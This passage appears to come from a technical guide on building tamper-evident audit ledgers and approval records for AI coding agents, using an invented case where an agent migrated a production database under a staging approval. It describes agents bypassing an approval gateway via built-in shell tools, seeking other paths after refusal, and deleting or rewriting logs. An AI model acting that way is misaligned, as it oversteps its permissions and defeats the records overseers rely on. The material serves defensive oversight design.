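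The "connected to" line is the hardest to fill in. The harness receives the shell command and its output, which may not include the address. Either the migration program must report its connection, or a component between the agent and the database must record it.

The file hash is the same in all three records, so the script that ran on production was the one the agent had tested. But the tests used a temporary database, and passing them showed little about how the script would treat real invoices.

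### Measuring whether a record is good enough

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues propose a test of whether a record would support an audit. They write the auditor's verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action, c is its context, ν is the finding ("comply" or "violate"), r is the responsible component or chain, and σ is the record's protection against changes. Each of the first four elements depends on a different property of the record.

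*Action recoverability* concerns what happened. It has two measures. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all. Record fidelity is the average share of necessary fields that survive for the actions that do appear:

RF = (1 / |S_cov|) × Σ |F_obs(s) ∩ F̂(s)| / |F_obs(s)|

S_cov is the set of actions that appear in the record, F_obs(s) is the set of fields needed to reconstruct action s, and F̂(s) is the set of fields a reader can recover. Suppose events 3 to 7 are the relevant actions, each needs four fields, and only the database reached at event 6 is missing. Coverage is 5/5 = 1, and fidelity is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.75 + 1) / 5 = 0.95. The record scores almost perfectly even though it omits the most important fact in the case, so a team should check critical fields individually instead of relying on the average.

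*Lifecycle coverage* is how fully a record covers phases such as retries, approvals and handoffs to other agents. It measures the share of phases recorded and the amount of activity in the missing ones. The amount matters because a record with 90% of the phases could lack one step or a thousand. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the share alone can't distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may help tell the two apart.

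*Policy checkability* is the share of rules that someone can check from the record. *Responsibility attribution* is the share of actions with a complete chain from the immediate executor back to the person who started the work. For event 6, that chain runs from the migration program through the agent to Dana. It doesn't include whoever put the production address in the settings file. When several components jointly cause an outcome, Nian and colleagues replace the chain with a graph of influences. An investigator could start such a graph from the "settings read" line.

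Their proposition about missing fields applies to policy checkability. If no relevant entry contains a field that a rule needs, the result is ⊥ (undecidable), because a decision requires the recovered fields together to include every field the rule needs.

Without the "connected to" line in event 6, the result for the rule "a migration may run on production only after an approval that names production" is ⊥, because the remaining record doesn't show whether the command reached staging or production. If it reached staging, the rule didn't apply and the agent complied. If it reached production, the agent broke the rule, because Dana's approval named only staging. The option `--env staging` doesn't settle the matter, since the settings file determines which address "staging" refers to.

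The fields must be defined narrowly for this to work, so "target approved" and "target reached" must be separate. If they were a single "target" field, the word "staging" in Dana's approval would supply it, and the proposition would no longer apply even though the reader still wouldn't know where the migration ran. A missing field is not always harmful. If Dana had approved both databases, the agent would have complied wherever the command went. The proposition is most useful to ledger designers, who can list the organisation's rules, write down the facts each one might depend on, and check that the schema has a place for them.

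Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the framework covers only rules that a machine can check, that it offers no guidance on which scores are high enough, and that nobody has yet used it for a complete audit of a single system.

### The cost of recording and the limits of recovery

Nian and colleagues cite the overhead of AEGIS to show that detailed records are practical. Across 1,000 consecutive tool calls on a local deployment, AEGIS added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, with at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls and 23.1 milliseconds for 99%. (The labels in the paper's chart differ slightly, with a median of 8.1.) Users would hardly notice this delay, since a model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond.

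The measurement covers argument extraction, a round trip to the checking service, classification and policy evaluation. Yuan and colleagues don't list signing or storing the record, so a complete entry may take longer. A distant server would add network delay, and a human review could add minutes. Two of the three AEGIS authors also worked on *Auditable Agents*, which acknowledges that all its evidence comes from its authors' own tools.

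The framework paper also covers what an auditor can recover after the logs are gone. It relies on experiments in *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which tested a method for identifying which agent wrote each part of a text. As each agent generates text, the method slightly shifts the probabilities of the next word or word fragment in a pattern that depends on that agent's secret key. An auditor who holds all the keys can later move a window along the text, score how well each stretch fits each agent's pattern, and mark a boundary where the best match changes.

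With groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of the text fragments to the right agent. Two existing watermarking methods, adapted to the task, achieved 74.4% to 84.2%. Two language models given only the plain text never exceeded 32.1%.

In a harder test, three diagnostic procedures had to identify which agent had caused a failure from the transcript of the failed task. When the transcripts included the agents' names and the hidden signals, the procedures were right in 33.1% to 54.2% of cases. After the researchers removed the names, the procedures were right in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases with the signals and 0% to 4.2% without them. The signals helped, but about three in four answers were still wrong when the names were missing.

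The method works only if the agents embedded the signals when they generated the text, so it can't help with old, unmarked output. It also needs access to the model's word probabilities. Heavy rewriting weakens the signals, and the experiments didn't test attempts to remove or forge them. More importantly for a ledger, the method can recover who wrote a text but not what actions they took. In the "billing" case, it might identify which of several agents wrote the closing message, but not which database the migration reached. Later analysis can't restore a field that no entry captured and that left no trace in the surviving content.

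### Searching the record

Fields also make a record easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated incidents and compared searches by field with text searches of a plain JSON log. They measured precision, the share of returned entries that were relevant.

One scenario involved prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains hidden instructions for it. The first query was for the policy check on a destructive command. A text search for "policy_eval" or "guardrail" returned 79 entries, only one of them correct, for a precision of 0.013. Searching the policy field for the rule's name had a precision of 1.0. The second query was for whether another agent had delegated the destructive action. A text search for "delegation" returned 13 entries, one of them correct, for a precision of 0.077, compared with 1.0 for the field search.

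These gaps probably overstate the benefit. The field search was for the exact rule, while the text search used general terms that appear throughout the log. A second scenario, in which a command went to the wrong environment, is much closer to event 6, and the difference was small. A text search for "staging" returned two entries, and the field search returned only the relevant one.

Bindschaedler and colleagues list further weaknesses: they wrote the queries themselves, the failures were simulated, each query ran once, and the baseline was plain JSON logging instead of a mature audit system. The experiment makes a reasonable case for an environment field, but it doesn't show how much time a real investigator would save. Fields are also useful only when the agent's activity produces data for them. In a separate test with 38 events from real coding-agent runs, none was an approval or a delegation.

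### Whether to store the model's reasoning

Many models generate reasoning text before they make a tool call. If the reasoning for event 6 included a remark that the staging address looked like a production server, an investigator would learn that the agent had detected the mismatch and gone ahead anyway. Reasoning text may also show alternatives the model considered, which never appear in a list of commands.

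The Flight Recorder deliberately leaves out the agent's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that the form of this reasoning varies between providers and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that providers' contracts may prohibit logging it. Surapani and colleagues add that a complete log is an attractive target for attackers because it contains intermediate reasoning, personal data and details of access credentials.

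Reasoning may also be inaccurate, because it is generated text and need not reflect what led to the tool call. A model can write "I will only touch staging" and then propose a command for production. An investigator who relied on that sentence would be using the agent's own account to clear the agent. Yuan and colleagues list automatic comparison of reasoning with tool calls as future work for AEGIS.

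As a compromise, Sharif suggests an optional hash of the reasoning in place of the text. A reader can use the hash to confirm that a copy of the text kept elsewhere hasn't changed, but if nobody keeps the text, the hash is useless as an explanation.

Most teams would probably do best to keep the reasoning in a separate store with restricted access, put its hash in the ledger, and treat the reasoning as a source of leads. The ledger itself should identify the files and tool outputs the model received, with their hashes. If the agent had read a file containing the production address, that is useful to know whether or not the reasoning mentions it.

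### Reconstructing a decision and rerunning the model

Giving the model the same prompt again would prove little about whether the record of event 6 is correct. Models usually generate text partly at random, the provider may have changed or withdrawn the model, and the files and services around it may be different. A rerun that selected production would show only that the model can make this mistake, and the original record could still be correct if the rerun selected staging. A rerun with real tools could also repeat the damage, so it should take place in an isolated copy of the system. Many reruns there could provide an estimate of how often the mistake occurs, which would help with prevention.

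Reconstruction uses the recorded inputs, commands and effects, without involving the AI model. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) contains a formal result on when this succeeds. In its formal model of cooperating agents, each entry identifies an update and lists all of its effects on the system's state. Anyone who starts from the same state and applies the entries in order must reach the same later state, except in fields that the formal model's designers declared inessential.

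The condition that entries list all effects is hard to meet. Event 3 can meet it if the team keeps the file's old and new contents along with their hashes. The record of event 6 contains an exit code and a schema version, which show that the migration ran but not which invoices it changed. To reconstruct the database, an engineer would need a backup from before 10:05:13 and a log of every later change, including those that customers made during the migration.

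## Recording who approved what

In the invented "billing" case, the record of event 6 contains the line "approval used: e-064 (Dana, staging)". This line only points to another entry, so a reader has to check e-064 for evidence that Dana allowed the production run, and that entry may contain very little. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, audited ten software packages for building or connecting agents and found that they typically store an approval as an unsigned true-or-false value or flag.

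### What counts as an approval

Teams often treat other records as if they were approvals, although none of the following establishes a person's consent by itself.

| Record | Who makes it | What it could show about event 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission setting | A user or administrator, in advance | A rule allowed commands of this type |
| Click in the agent's interface | The harness | Somebody using Dana's account answered "yes" to a question |
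| Code review | The service that hosts the repository | A reviewer accepted the text of the migration file |
| Grant | A system the agent does not control | That system permitted a stated action for a stated time |

A click can express real consent, but the harness both asks the question and records the answer, so a faulty or manipulated harness could write the same entry without Dana clicking. Kodathala (2026) argues in *aiAuthZ* that a permission system inside a compromised process is compromised too. The IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft on how agents should obtain permissions, says that confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The agent has to tie them to a grant from an authorization server, a separate system that signs users in and issues permissions. A working group has since adopted this draft and replaced it with a successor, according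 to the status page for the IETF's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*.

A grant can also exist without an approval, because the same draft lets an agent obtain access on its own behalf, with no user involved. A ledger therefore needs to record the person's decision, the grant and the link between them. *Authorization Evidence and Audit Trail for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the server put cryptographic proof of the user's confirmation into the access token, the credential the agent presents to a service.

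Approval applies to actions rather than to the files examined in code review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey study of developers, points out that one developer may have to make both kinds of decision during a single task, and that little is known about whether careful reviewers are also careful approvers. In the "billing" case, the branch reached the server at 10:47, about 42 minutes after the migration started, so nobody reviewing the pull request could have authorised event 6.

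### What to record

The following fields cover most disputes about an approval.

| Field | What a reader can settle with it |
|---|---|
| Approver and method of sign-in | Whether a particular person answered, or only somebody using an open session |
| Action and arguments, or their hash | Which command, script and target the consent covered |
| Text displayed, and who composed it | Whether the question matched the action |
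| Scope | Whether the consent covered one run, a batch or a standing permission |
| Time and expiry | Whether the approval came first and was still valid |
| Policy and version | Which rule applied, and whether this person could give the approval |
| Decision | Whether the person approved or refused |
| Withdrawal | When consent ended, and who ended it |
| Grant ID | Where to check the approval in a separate system |

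*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), an individual draft from a company that develops an approval protocol, also includes most of these fields. In the draft, the approver signs a hash of the policy along with the action, so an approval under one version of a policy does not count under another version with the same name. The party that proposes an action can't approve it. An "audience" field identifies the system that will act on the approval, which prevents the agent from presenting it to a different system. But the signature proves only that somebody used the key registered to an approver. Whoever runs the directory of approvers has to vouch for who that approver is.

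The displayed text matters because the approver may see only a summary. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Kodathala and colleagues compared two kinds of approval card, using 15 language models in place of human approvers. With a description written by the agent, the models caught 30% of the harmful requests. With a card that trusted software had built from the actual tool call, they caught 98%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, mostly because of a placeholder in the test material. These results show that the source of the text can change the decision, which is reason enough to record the source, although an experiment without people can't show how often Dana would notice a mismatch.

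Refusals need the same detail as approvals. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal. That is often useful, but it can feel like overreach if the person objected to the purpose of the action rather than the command itself. If Dana had refused `./migrate up --env production` and the ledger stored only that command, a reader couldn't tell whether she would also have objected to the agent connecting to the database another way. An optional field for the reason for a refusal would help.

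A withdrawal has to be a new entry that points back to the approval, since nobody may edit an append-only ledger. The IETF draft prohibits systems from using stored permissions after a withdrawal. To check this, a reader needs to know when the person withdrew consent and when the executing system received notice of the withdrawal.

The record of event 5 could look like this. All its values are invented.

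```
event:             5, migration on staging approved
entry:             e-064, run r-142-1
caused by:         e-063 (approval request)
versions:          e-001
approver:          account "dana"
  fresh sign-in:   none
  answered in:     agent's interface
decision:          approved
action:            shell, "./migrate up --env staging"
  script:          db/migrations/0142_totals.sql, hash c41b...
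  target:          label "staging", address not looked up
text displayed:    "Run the totals migration on staging?"
  composed by:     agent
scope:             one run
time:              10:03:41 UTC
expires:           10:18:41 UTC
policy:            migrations, version 5
grant:             none
```

This record is detailed enough for a reader to see its weaknesses. Dana did not sign in to answer, so another program running under her account could have answered instead. The agent wrote the question, and nobody looked up which address "staging" referred to before asking her. No separate system issued a grant.

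### Binding an approval to an action

Kodathala and colleagues cite European rules that address a similar problem in remote payments. The rules require the code that a customer enters to be linked to the amount and the payee, so the code becomes invalid if either changes. The same idea works for an agent's actions in four steps.

1. Software fixes the arguments. It looks up every value that the command would otherwise look up later, such as the database address, and writes the result in one canonical form so that the same action always produces the same bytes. *Faramesh* (2026), which describes a system for controlling agents' actions, gives the example of two email requests whose fields are in a different order. Both produce the same string.
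2. The software hashes that string.
3. A separate system builds a description from the same string, shows it to the person and asks them to sign in and decide. If they approve, it issues a grant that contains the hash, the approver, an expiry time and a limit on the number of uses.
4. Immediately before execution, the component that will carry out the action rebuilds the string from what it is about to run, hashes it and compares the result with the hash in the grant. It refuses if they differ. If they match, it marks the grant as used and proceeds.

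For event 6, the string in step 1 could be:

```
{"command":["./migrate","up","--env","staging"],
 "database":"billing",
 "host":"db-prod.example.com",
 "script":"c41b..."}
```

The limit on uses matters for migrations, because running one twice can damage data even if the first run was correct. In *Agenra* (2026), a formally verified design for authorising agents' tool calls, each permit covers one exact operation with its arguments. The software marks the permit as used before the tool runs. If another rule blocks or pauses the call, the permit stays unused. Kodathala and colleagues found that five of the approval mechanisms they tested had a weaker form of this protection and would carry out an approved action again if somebody restored an earlier saved state of the run.

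Their own reference design stores the approved call and executes the stored copy. The agent can request execution, but nothing runs if it sends different arguments.

None of this helps if the agent can reach the database another way. Kodathala tested an external gateway with two agent systems and left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model used those tools for the sensitive action, so the gateway could not check it. In the "billing" case, only the component in step 4 should hold the production password.

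Software often omits these steps by default. Kodathala and colleagues were able to measure whether eight approval mechanisms tied the approval to the action. Three did, one did partially, and the other four allowed the action to change after approval. The researchers concluded from the programming interfaces that none of the audited packages produced an approval record that an outsider could verify. They did not test Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor, and they note that a careful team can close several of the gaps itself.

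### Why the command text is not enough

An environment variable is a named value that a program receives from the process that starts it. Suppose `config/local.env` sets a variable containing the address of the staging database, and the migration program reads that variable when run with `--env staging`. Events 5 and 6 contain the same command text, `./migrate up --env staging`, so the hash of that text is also the same. A check that hashes only the command text would pass no matter which database the variable pointed to.

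Adding the address to the hash only catches changes made between the approval and the run. In this case, the settings file had the same hash, 5d77..., at events 2 and 6, so the wrong address was there all along. If the software had looked up the address before asking Dana, the approved and executed strings would both have contained db-prod.example.com, and their hashes would have matched.

| Check | Address changes after the approval | Address is wrong from the start |
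|---|---|---|
| Hash of the command text | Passes | Passes |
| Hash that includes the address | Blocks the run | Passes, though the approver could have seen the address |
| Hash that includes the address, plus a list of staging addresses kept outside the workspace | Blocks the run | Blocks the request |

The last row depends on somebody keeping the list correct. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026), a working draft on coding agents, reports a related limit. A token that bound an approval's recorded fields barely helped when the command text stayed the same and only its effect changed.

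Another solution is for the target system to require the approval. The IETF's *Txn Challenge* (2026) describes a scheme in which a protected system can respond to a request by demanding approval for that particular operation. The agent takes the demand to an authorization server, which obtains any approval it needs and issues a token describing the operation. The agent then presents the token to the protected system. With a gateway like this in front of the production database, Dana would have had to approve or refuse a production run, whatever the settings file called the database. The scheme is still a draft, and a team would probably have to build the database gateway itself.

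### Three emails and three verdicts

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, use a constructed case to show how approvals and grants affect an audit. A firm's agent summarises documents and emails them, and the firm claims that "a person approves every external email". Before anyone looks at the records, the researchers narrow this to a claim that an auditor can check: every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March met version 3 of policy P-7. The policy requires a signed-in person to approve a grant before the email goes out, and the grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash.

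The evidence comes from the agent's log, the authorization server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries. There are three possible verdicts on the claim:

- *Supported* means that the evidence shows the records captured every email covered by the claim, and that each one met the policy.
- *Contradicted* means that the records establish at least one violation. If the violation is a missing grant, the log that should contain the grant must be complete for the relevant period.
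- *Undecidable* covers everything else, and the auditor has to identify the record that is missing.

The first email, tx-19, went out on 4 March. The agent's log refers to grant g-5531. The server recorded at 10:02:11 that the user Alvarez had approved that grant for the same recipient and attachment. The gateway recorded the delivery at 10:02:15 with a matching hash. This email met the policy, but the claim about March isn't supported until every other delivery is matched in the same way.

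The second, tx-23, went to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log records a confirmation by Alvarez in the chat interface but no grant, and the server's log has no grant that covers the email. If the server's log is complete, this email alone contradicts the claim. Alvarez may have intended to send it, but that doesn't change the verdict, because the policy required a grant.

For tx-31, the agent's log has neither a reference to a grant nor the identifier that would link the email to other records. The server's log for that hour was lost during a storage migration. A grant may have existed, so whether the email was a violation is undecidable. Zhao and colleagues consider reporting a violation here an error, and treat the lost log as a separate record-keeping fault.

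They also prove, under an explicit model, that a verdict of "supported" is impossible when certain records are missing. The case is a teaching example, and nobody has yet tested the method on a real deployment.

In the "billing" case, the method's verdict depends on how the rule is worded. If the rule is "a person must agree to every production migration", the verdict is undecidable, because Dana might have agreed to event 6 in a conversation that no system recorded. If the rule is "every production migration needs a prior grant that specifies production", and a complete log of grants contains none for event 6, the verdict is contradicted, even if Dana agreed in an unrecorded conversation.

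### Permissions that cover more than one action

*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that users of Copilot CLI and Codex can approve a single action or give a wider permission that lasts at least until the session ends. A ledger should store a standing permission once, with its exact wording, author and expiry, and refer to it from every action that relies on it. If the harness instead wrote "approved by Dana" beside each action, a reader would conclude that she had looked at all of them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an analysis of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later context. The ledger should therefore also record when and why the permission was given, to help a reader judge whether it still fitted when the agent used it.

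When a classifier reviews actions instead of a person, the entry should be labelled as an automated decision and include the classifier's version. The ledger should also record who switched the mode on, but as the person who changed the setting, not as the approver of each action. The same paper cites a benchmark with deliberately ambiguous prompts, in which such systems missed some actions that went beyond what the user had allowed.

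A batch approval covers a stated set of actions. Policy P-7 allows one grant to list several documents for one recipient, so a person can approve them all at once and an auditor can still match each email to the list. The ledger needs the full list, or exact limits such as "up to five runs on db-staging.example.com before 18:00", along with an entry for each use.

Shared accounts weaken all these records. In another part of the email case, the mail gateway shows four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, while the agent's log contains three. An auditor can't tell whether the agent or a person using the same account sent the fourth. The "billing" case has the same problem, because the agent can act as "dana". The IETF draft's access tokens avoid this by identifying the agent and the user in separate fields.

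An agent may also hand part of its task to a sub-agent. Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether that party may do what it asks. They add that in a well-formed system, authority can only narrow as it passes between parties. If Dana's agent had delegated the migration to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's permission could have covered staging at most, not production. The ledger should record each handoff with the sub-agent's identity, the permission passed on and the ID of the permission it came from. A reader can then compare the two permissions to see whether the authority grew.

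### Every action or a limited batch

Approving every action gives the most specific record if people read the prompts, but recent evidence suggests that many do not. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, which the paper attributes to sessions with hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt was uninformative (some reports fall into both groups). People mostly report things that go wrong, so these figures don't show how often automatic approval causes harm, or whether the same users would have caught the mistakes by reading each prompt.

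*Let the Agent Do It?* adds that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust. A long series of "yes" entries is therefore weak evidence that the approver was satisfied with the agent's work. The software can add to the approver's burden, since none of the seven approval mechanisms that Kodathala and colleagues could test for a limit on requests had one. In five packages, a single model response raised 20 requests at once.

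*From Delegation to Action Approval* cites Claude Code usage data in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them may have moved from answering approval prompts to watching the work. A ledger that records approvals but not interruptions would make these users look less attentive than they were.

A person who approves actions in batches makes fewer decisions and can give each one more attention. Zhao and colleagues defend batches on similar grounds, warning that approving each action separately may encourage automation bias, a tendency to accept whatever a machine proposes. But one mistake in the limits of a batch affects every action within it. Dana could reasonably approve a day's migrations on staging, where she can restore the data, if the limits include the real database address. A production migration is rarer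 and harder to undo, so it should have its own approval.

Fewer, better prompts may improve decisions, but no field in the ledger can show what the approver understood. Schrock's draft lets the approver sign a hash of the displayed text, but states that a successful check of the hash doesn't prove that the approver understood the text, or even that it appeared on the screen. Response times don't prove understanding either. If the card for event 5 had contained "db-prod.example.com" and Dana had approved it after two seconds, a reader would have reason to suspect that she hadn't read it, but she might have read the address and assumed that it belonged to staging.

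## Making a single log tamper-evident: hash chains, changing keys and signatures

In the invented "billing" case, the record of event 5 contains the word "staging" four times. If somebody changed all four to "production", Dana would appear to have approved the production run. A later reader of an ordinary file or database table would have no way to notice the change.

A *tamper-evident* ledger lets a reader detect changes, while a *tamper-resistant* one makes them difficult to make, for example through file permissions or a locked server room. A ledger can be *append-only* because of a software rule, which an administrator can usually switch off, or because the hardware can't overwrite anything.

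A ledger can have one of these properties without the others. Anyone with write access can delete a text file, however many hashes it contains. As Schneier and Kelsey point out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, cryptography can reveal a deletion but can't prevent it. Preventing deletion takes something like a write-once disc or a paper printout. They mention Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

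### Who might change the log, and how

The right protection depends on who might make the change and what that party can reach.

| Who | What they can usually reach | A change they could make |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Every file its account can write to | Delete the log while clearing disk space, or remove a forbidden command |
| Its user, Dana | The same files, if the agent runs under her account | Turn her approval of event 5 into a refusal |
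| An administrator | The log's storage, its backups and often its keys | Alter any entry at any time |
| An intruder | Everything on the machine from the moment of entry | Remove the traces of the break-in |
| The organisation | All of the above | Write a new ledger before a customer asks for it |

Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, note that experienced attackers often target the logging system first, to hide what they did or frame someone else. Ma and Tsudik distinguish outsiders, who know none of the machine's secrets before they break in, from insiders, who already know some. Everyone in the table except the intruder may be an insider.

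The possible alterations are easier to list:

- *Edit*: "staging" becomes "production" in event 5.
- *Insertion*: a second approval, for production, appears between events 5 and 6.
- *Deletion*: event 6 disappears from the middle of the ledger.
- *Reordering*: an approval that came after the migration moves in front of it.
- *Truncation*: everything after event 5 disappears, so the ledger simply ends earlier.
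- *Full rewrite*: somebody produces a new ledger, with fresh hashes throughout.

Hash chains deal well with the first four if the attacker can't recompute the hashes. Truncation and full rewrites need more.

### One fixed sequence of bytes

Like an action that software binds to an approval, a ledger record needs a canonical form before hashing. Without one, software could write the same record as either of these two lines:

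```
{"event":5,"target":"staging"}
{"target": "staging", "event": 5}
```

Any program that reads JSON, the text format used here, will treat the two lines as the same record, but their hashes are completely different. If a database stores the first line and later returns the second, a ledger that nobody has edited fails its check. After a few false alarms, people may stop investigating failures, and someone who did edit an entry can blame the formatting.

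The canonical form must never give two different records the same byte sequence. This mistake is more dangerous than giving one record two different sequences, because somebody could swap the two records without changing the hash. For example, if the software joins a record's fields without separators, issue "14" with attempt "2" and issue "1" with attempt "42" both become "142".

Sharif's draft audit-trail format requires the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a published standard for this purpose, and forbids all alternatives because two programs that used different schemes couldn't check each other's logs. Another solution is to keep the exact bytes that the software hashed and never re-encode the record. This is simpler, but the bytes must stay unchanged through every export and database migration. Sharif's draft lets a team export records to a spreadsheet format for human readers, but the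 team may not treat the export as the authoritative copy, since it can lose optional fields.

### Building the chain

Let r₁ to r₈ be the encoded records of events 1 to 8. (A real ledger would have more entries, including two for event 6.) H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which returns 32 bytes for an input of any length, and ‖ means that two byte sequences follow each other directly. The chain starts from a fixed value h₀, here 32 zero bytes, and continues with

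hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

So h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ r₁), h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ r₂), and so on up to h₈ = H(h₇ ‖ r₈). Every hash is 32 bytes long, so it is always clear where the hash ends and the record begins. The last hash, h₈, depends on all eight records and their order, because each hash is part of the input to the next.

The ledger stores each record together with its hash. To check the ledger, a reader starts from h₀, recomputes every hash and compares the results with the stored values. The following table uses invented, shortened values to show what happens if somebody changes "staging" to "production" in event 5.

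| Event | Hash stored when the entry was new | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a19c... | a19c... |
| 2 | 07e4... | 07e4... |
| 3 | d35b... | d35b... |
| 4 | 5c80... | 5c80... |
| 5 | e62f... | 8b13... |
| 6 | 31b7... | c7f9... |
| 7 | 9ad6... | 20a5... |
| 8 | 4f0e... | b64d... |

If the attacker left the stored hashes alone, the check fails at event 5. It also fails at the unchanged events 6 to 8, because the recomputed h₅ changes every hash after it. The reader can check whether later records were also altered by starting again from the stored h₅. If the remaining hashes match, only event 5 changed. Insertions, deletions in the middle and reorderings also cause a mismatch at the first affected position.

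Sharif's format arranges the chain slightly differently. Each record contains the hash of the record before it, so an edit to event 5 would show up at event 6. No later hash covers the last record, event 8, so someone could change it unnoticed unless it has a signature or somebody has stored its hash separately.

A cleverer attacker also replaces the stored hashes. This requires no secret and only four hash computations, which take a laptop far less than a millisecond. The ledger now contains the values in the right-hand column, and the whole check passes. While recomputing the later hashes, the attacker can also change the record of event 6, which refers to an approval for "staging" and might otherwise reveal the edit.

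The change is detectable only if somebody holds an earlier copy of h₈ where the attacker can't replace it. That person compares 4f0e... with b64d... and knows that at least one of the eight records has changed. The copy takes up only 32 bytes, but it can't show which record changed or what it used to contain. The holder should also note that the hash belongs to entry 8, since the ledger will keep growing. (A signed statement of a log's length and latest hash is called a checkpoint.)

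Kodathala concedes the same point about aiAuthZ, the external gateway for agents' tool calls, which keeps its decisions in a hash-chained log. The agent can't rewrite the log because it has no credentials for the host that stores it. But someone who can rewrite the whole database could do so undetected unless a copy of the latest hash is kept outside it.

### A new key for every entry

The latest hash is copied outside the system only at intervals, so an intruder may break in between copies. A secret key can protect the entries written since the last copy.

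A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag computed from data and a secret key. Anyone with the key can check the tag and create new ones. If the logging machine used one key throughout, an intruder would find it and replace every tag. The machine can instead use a new key for each entry and destroy the old one. An intruder then finds only the current key, which can't create valid tags for earlier entries.

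This property, called *forward integrity*, means that someone who takes over the machine can't alter earlier entries without detection. Ma and Tsudik credit Bellare and Yee with first defining it for audit logs. Schneier and Kelsey combined changing keys with a hash chain, and the journal version of their paper, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, appeared in 1999. Apart from encryption, their method has four steps.

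1. Before the first entry, the logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere agree on a secret key k₁.
2. For entry i, the logging machine computes the hash hᵢ as before and a tag tᵢ = MAC(kᵢ, hᵢ). It stores the record, the hash and the tag.
3. It derives the next key, kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ).
4. It erases kᵢ.

The logging machine can easily hash k₆ to get k₇, but working backwards from k₇ to an unknown k₆ is infeasible for anyone. The trusted machine still has k₁, so it can derive every later key and check every tag.

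In the full design, each record also has its own encryption key, derived from that entry's kᵢ. The trusted machine can give out the key to a single record, so a customer could read event 6 without being able to read the rest of the ledger or change anything.

All of this depends on step 4. Schneier and Kelsey assume that the machine can erase a key beyond recovery, which may not be true of a build container. If the hosting platform saved a snapshot of the container's memory after event 2, anyone who finds the snapshot can read k₃ and forge every entry from event 3 on.

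Teams don't have to write this software themselves. syslog-ng's *secure-logging*, an extension to a common log collector, provides forward integrity for ordinary system logs.

### An intrusion after event 6

Suppose an intruder takes over the build machine just after it has recorded event 6 and erased k₆. The intruder finds six records with their hashes and tags, along with k₇.

| What the intruder tries | What happens |
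|---|---|
| Change event 5 | New tags for events 5 and 6 would need k₅ and k₆, so a check of every tag fails |
| Delete event 3 | The later hashes change and the old tags no longer fit them |
| Write a false event 7 or 8 | The forgery succeeds, because k₇ is available and k₈ follows from it |
| Add a backdated approval for production | The tag is valid, but the entry comes after event 6 |
| Delete event 6 and stop logging | The five remaining entries pass every check |
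| Delete event 6 and write something in its place | The sixth entry would need k₆, so the check fails |

Nothing can protect entries written after the break-in, as Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge, because the attacker then controls what the machine writes. (They write in one sentence that the attacker can't create future entries, but this can't be true of someone who holds the current key.) The backdated approval is at least suspicious, and it would be invalid under Sharif's draft, which requires that times in a session never run backwards.

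If the intruder breaks in after the machine has written the tag for event 6 but before it has erased k₆, they can also forge event 6.

The table assumes an intruder who arrives late, but a coding agent is on the machine from the start. If the agent can read the logging software's memory or key file, it can copy k₁ before event 1 and later rewrite the whole log. Changing keys therefore protect the log only against later break-ins. To protect it from the agent, a team has to run the logging software under another account or, better, on another machine.

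Tampering can also go unnoticed if readers don't check every tag. Schneier and Kelsey let a reader check the hash chain and send only the last hash and tag to the trusted machine, because they reasoned that one correct tag is enough to verify all earlier entries. Ma and Tsudik show how this fails after a break-in. The intruder changes event 5, recomputes h₅ and h₆, leaves t₅ and t₆ as they were, and adds an event 7 with a valid tag made from k₇. The chain is consistent and the last tag is correct, so the reader doesn't detect the change. It is detected only when somebody checks t₅ against the altered h₅. Ma and Tsudik call this a *delayed detection* attack, because the trusted machine may not test every tag until it receives the full log. Checking a MAC takes so little computation that a ledger's readers have no good reason to skip any tag.

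### Whoever keeps the first key

The trusted machine can derive every key, so it can both check and forge every tag. Anyone who holds k₁ can compute k₂ to k₈, write eight new records and give each a valid tag. A MAC also can't show which key holder created it.

If Dana's company keeps k₁ on a secure server, the company can trust the "billing" ledger even after a break-in on the build machine. A customer who received wrong invoices can't rely on the tags, because the company could have produced them the day before the meeting. If the customer held k₁ instead, the company couldn't rely on the tags for the same reason.

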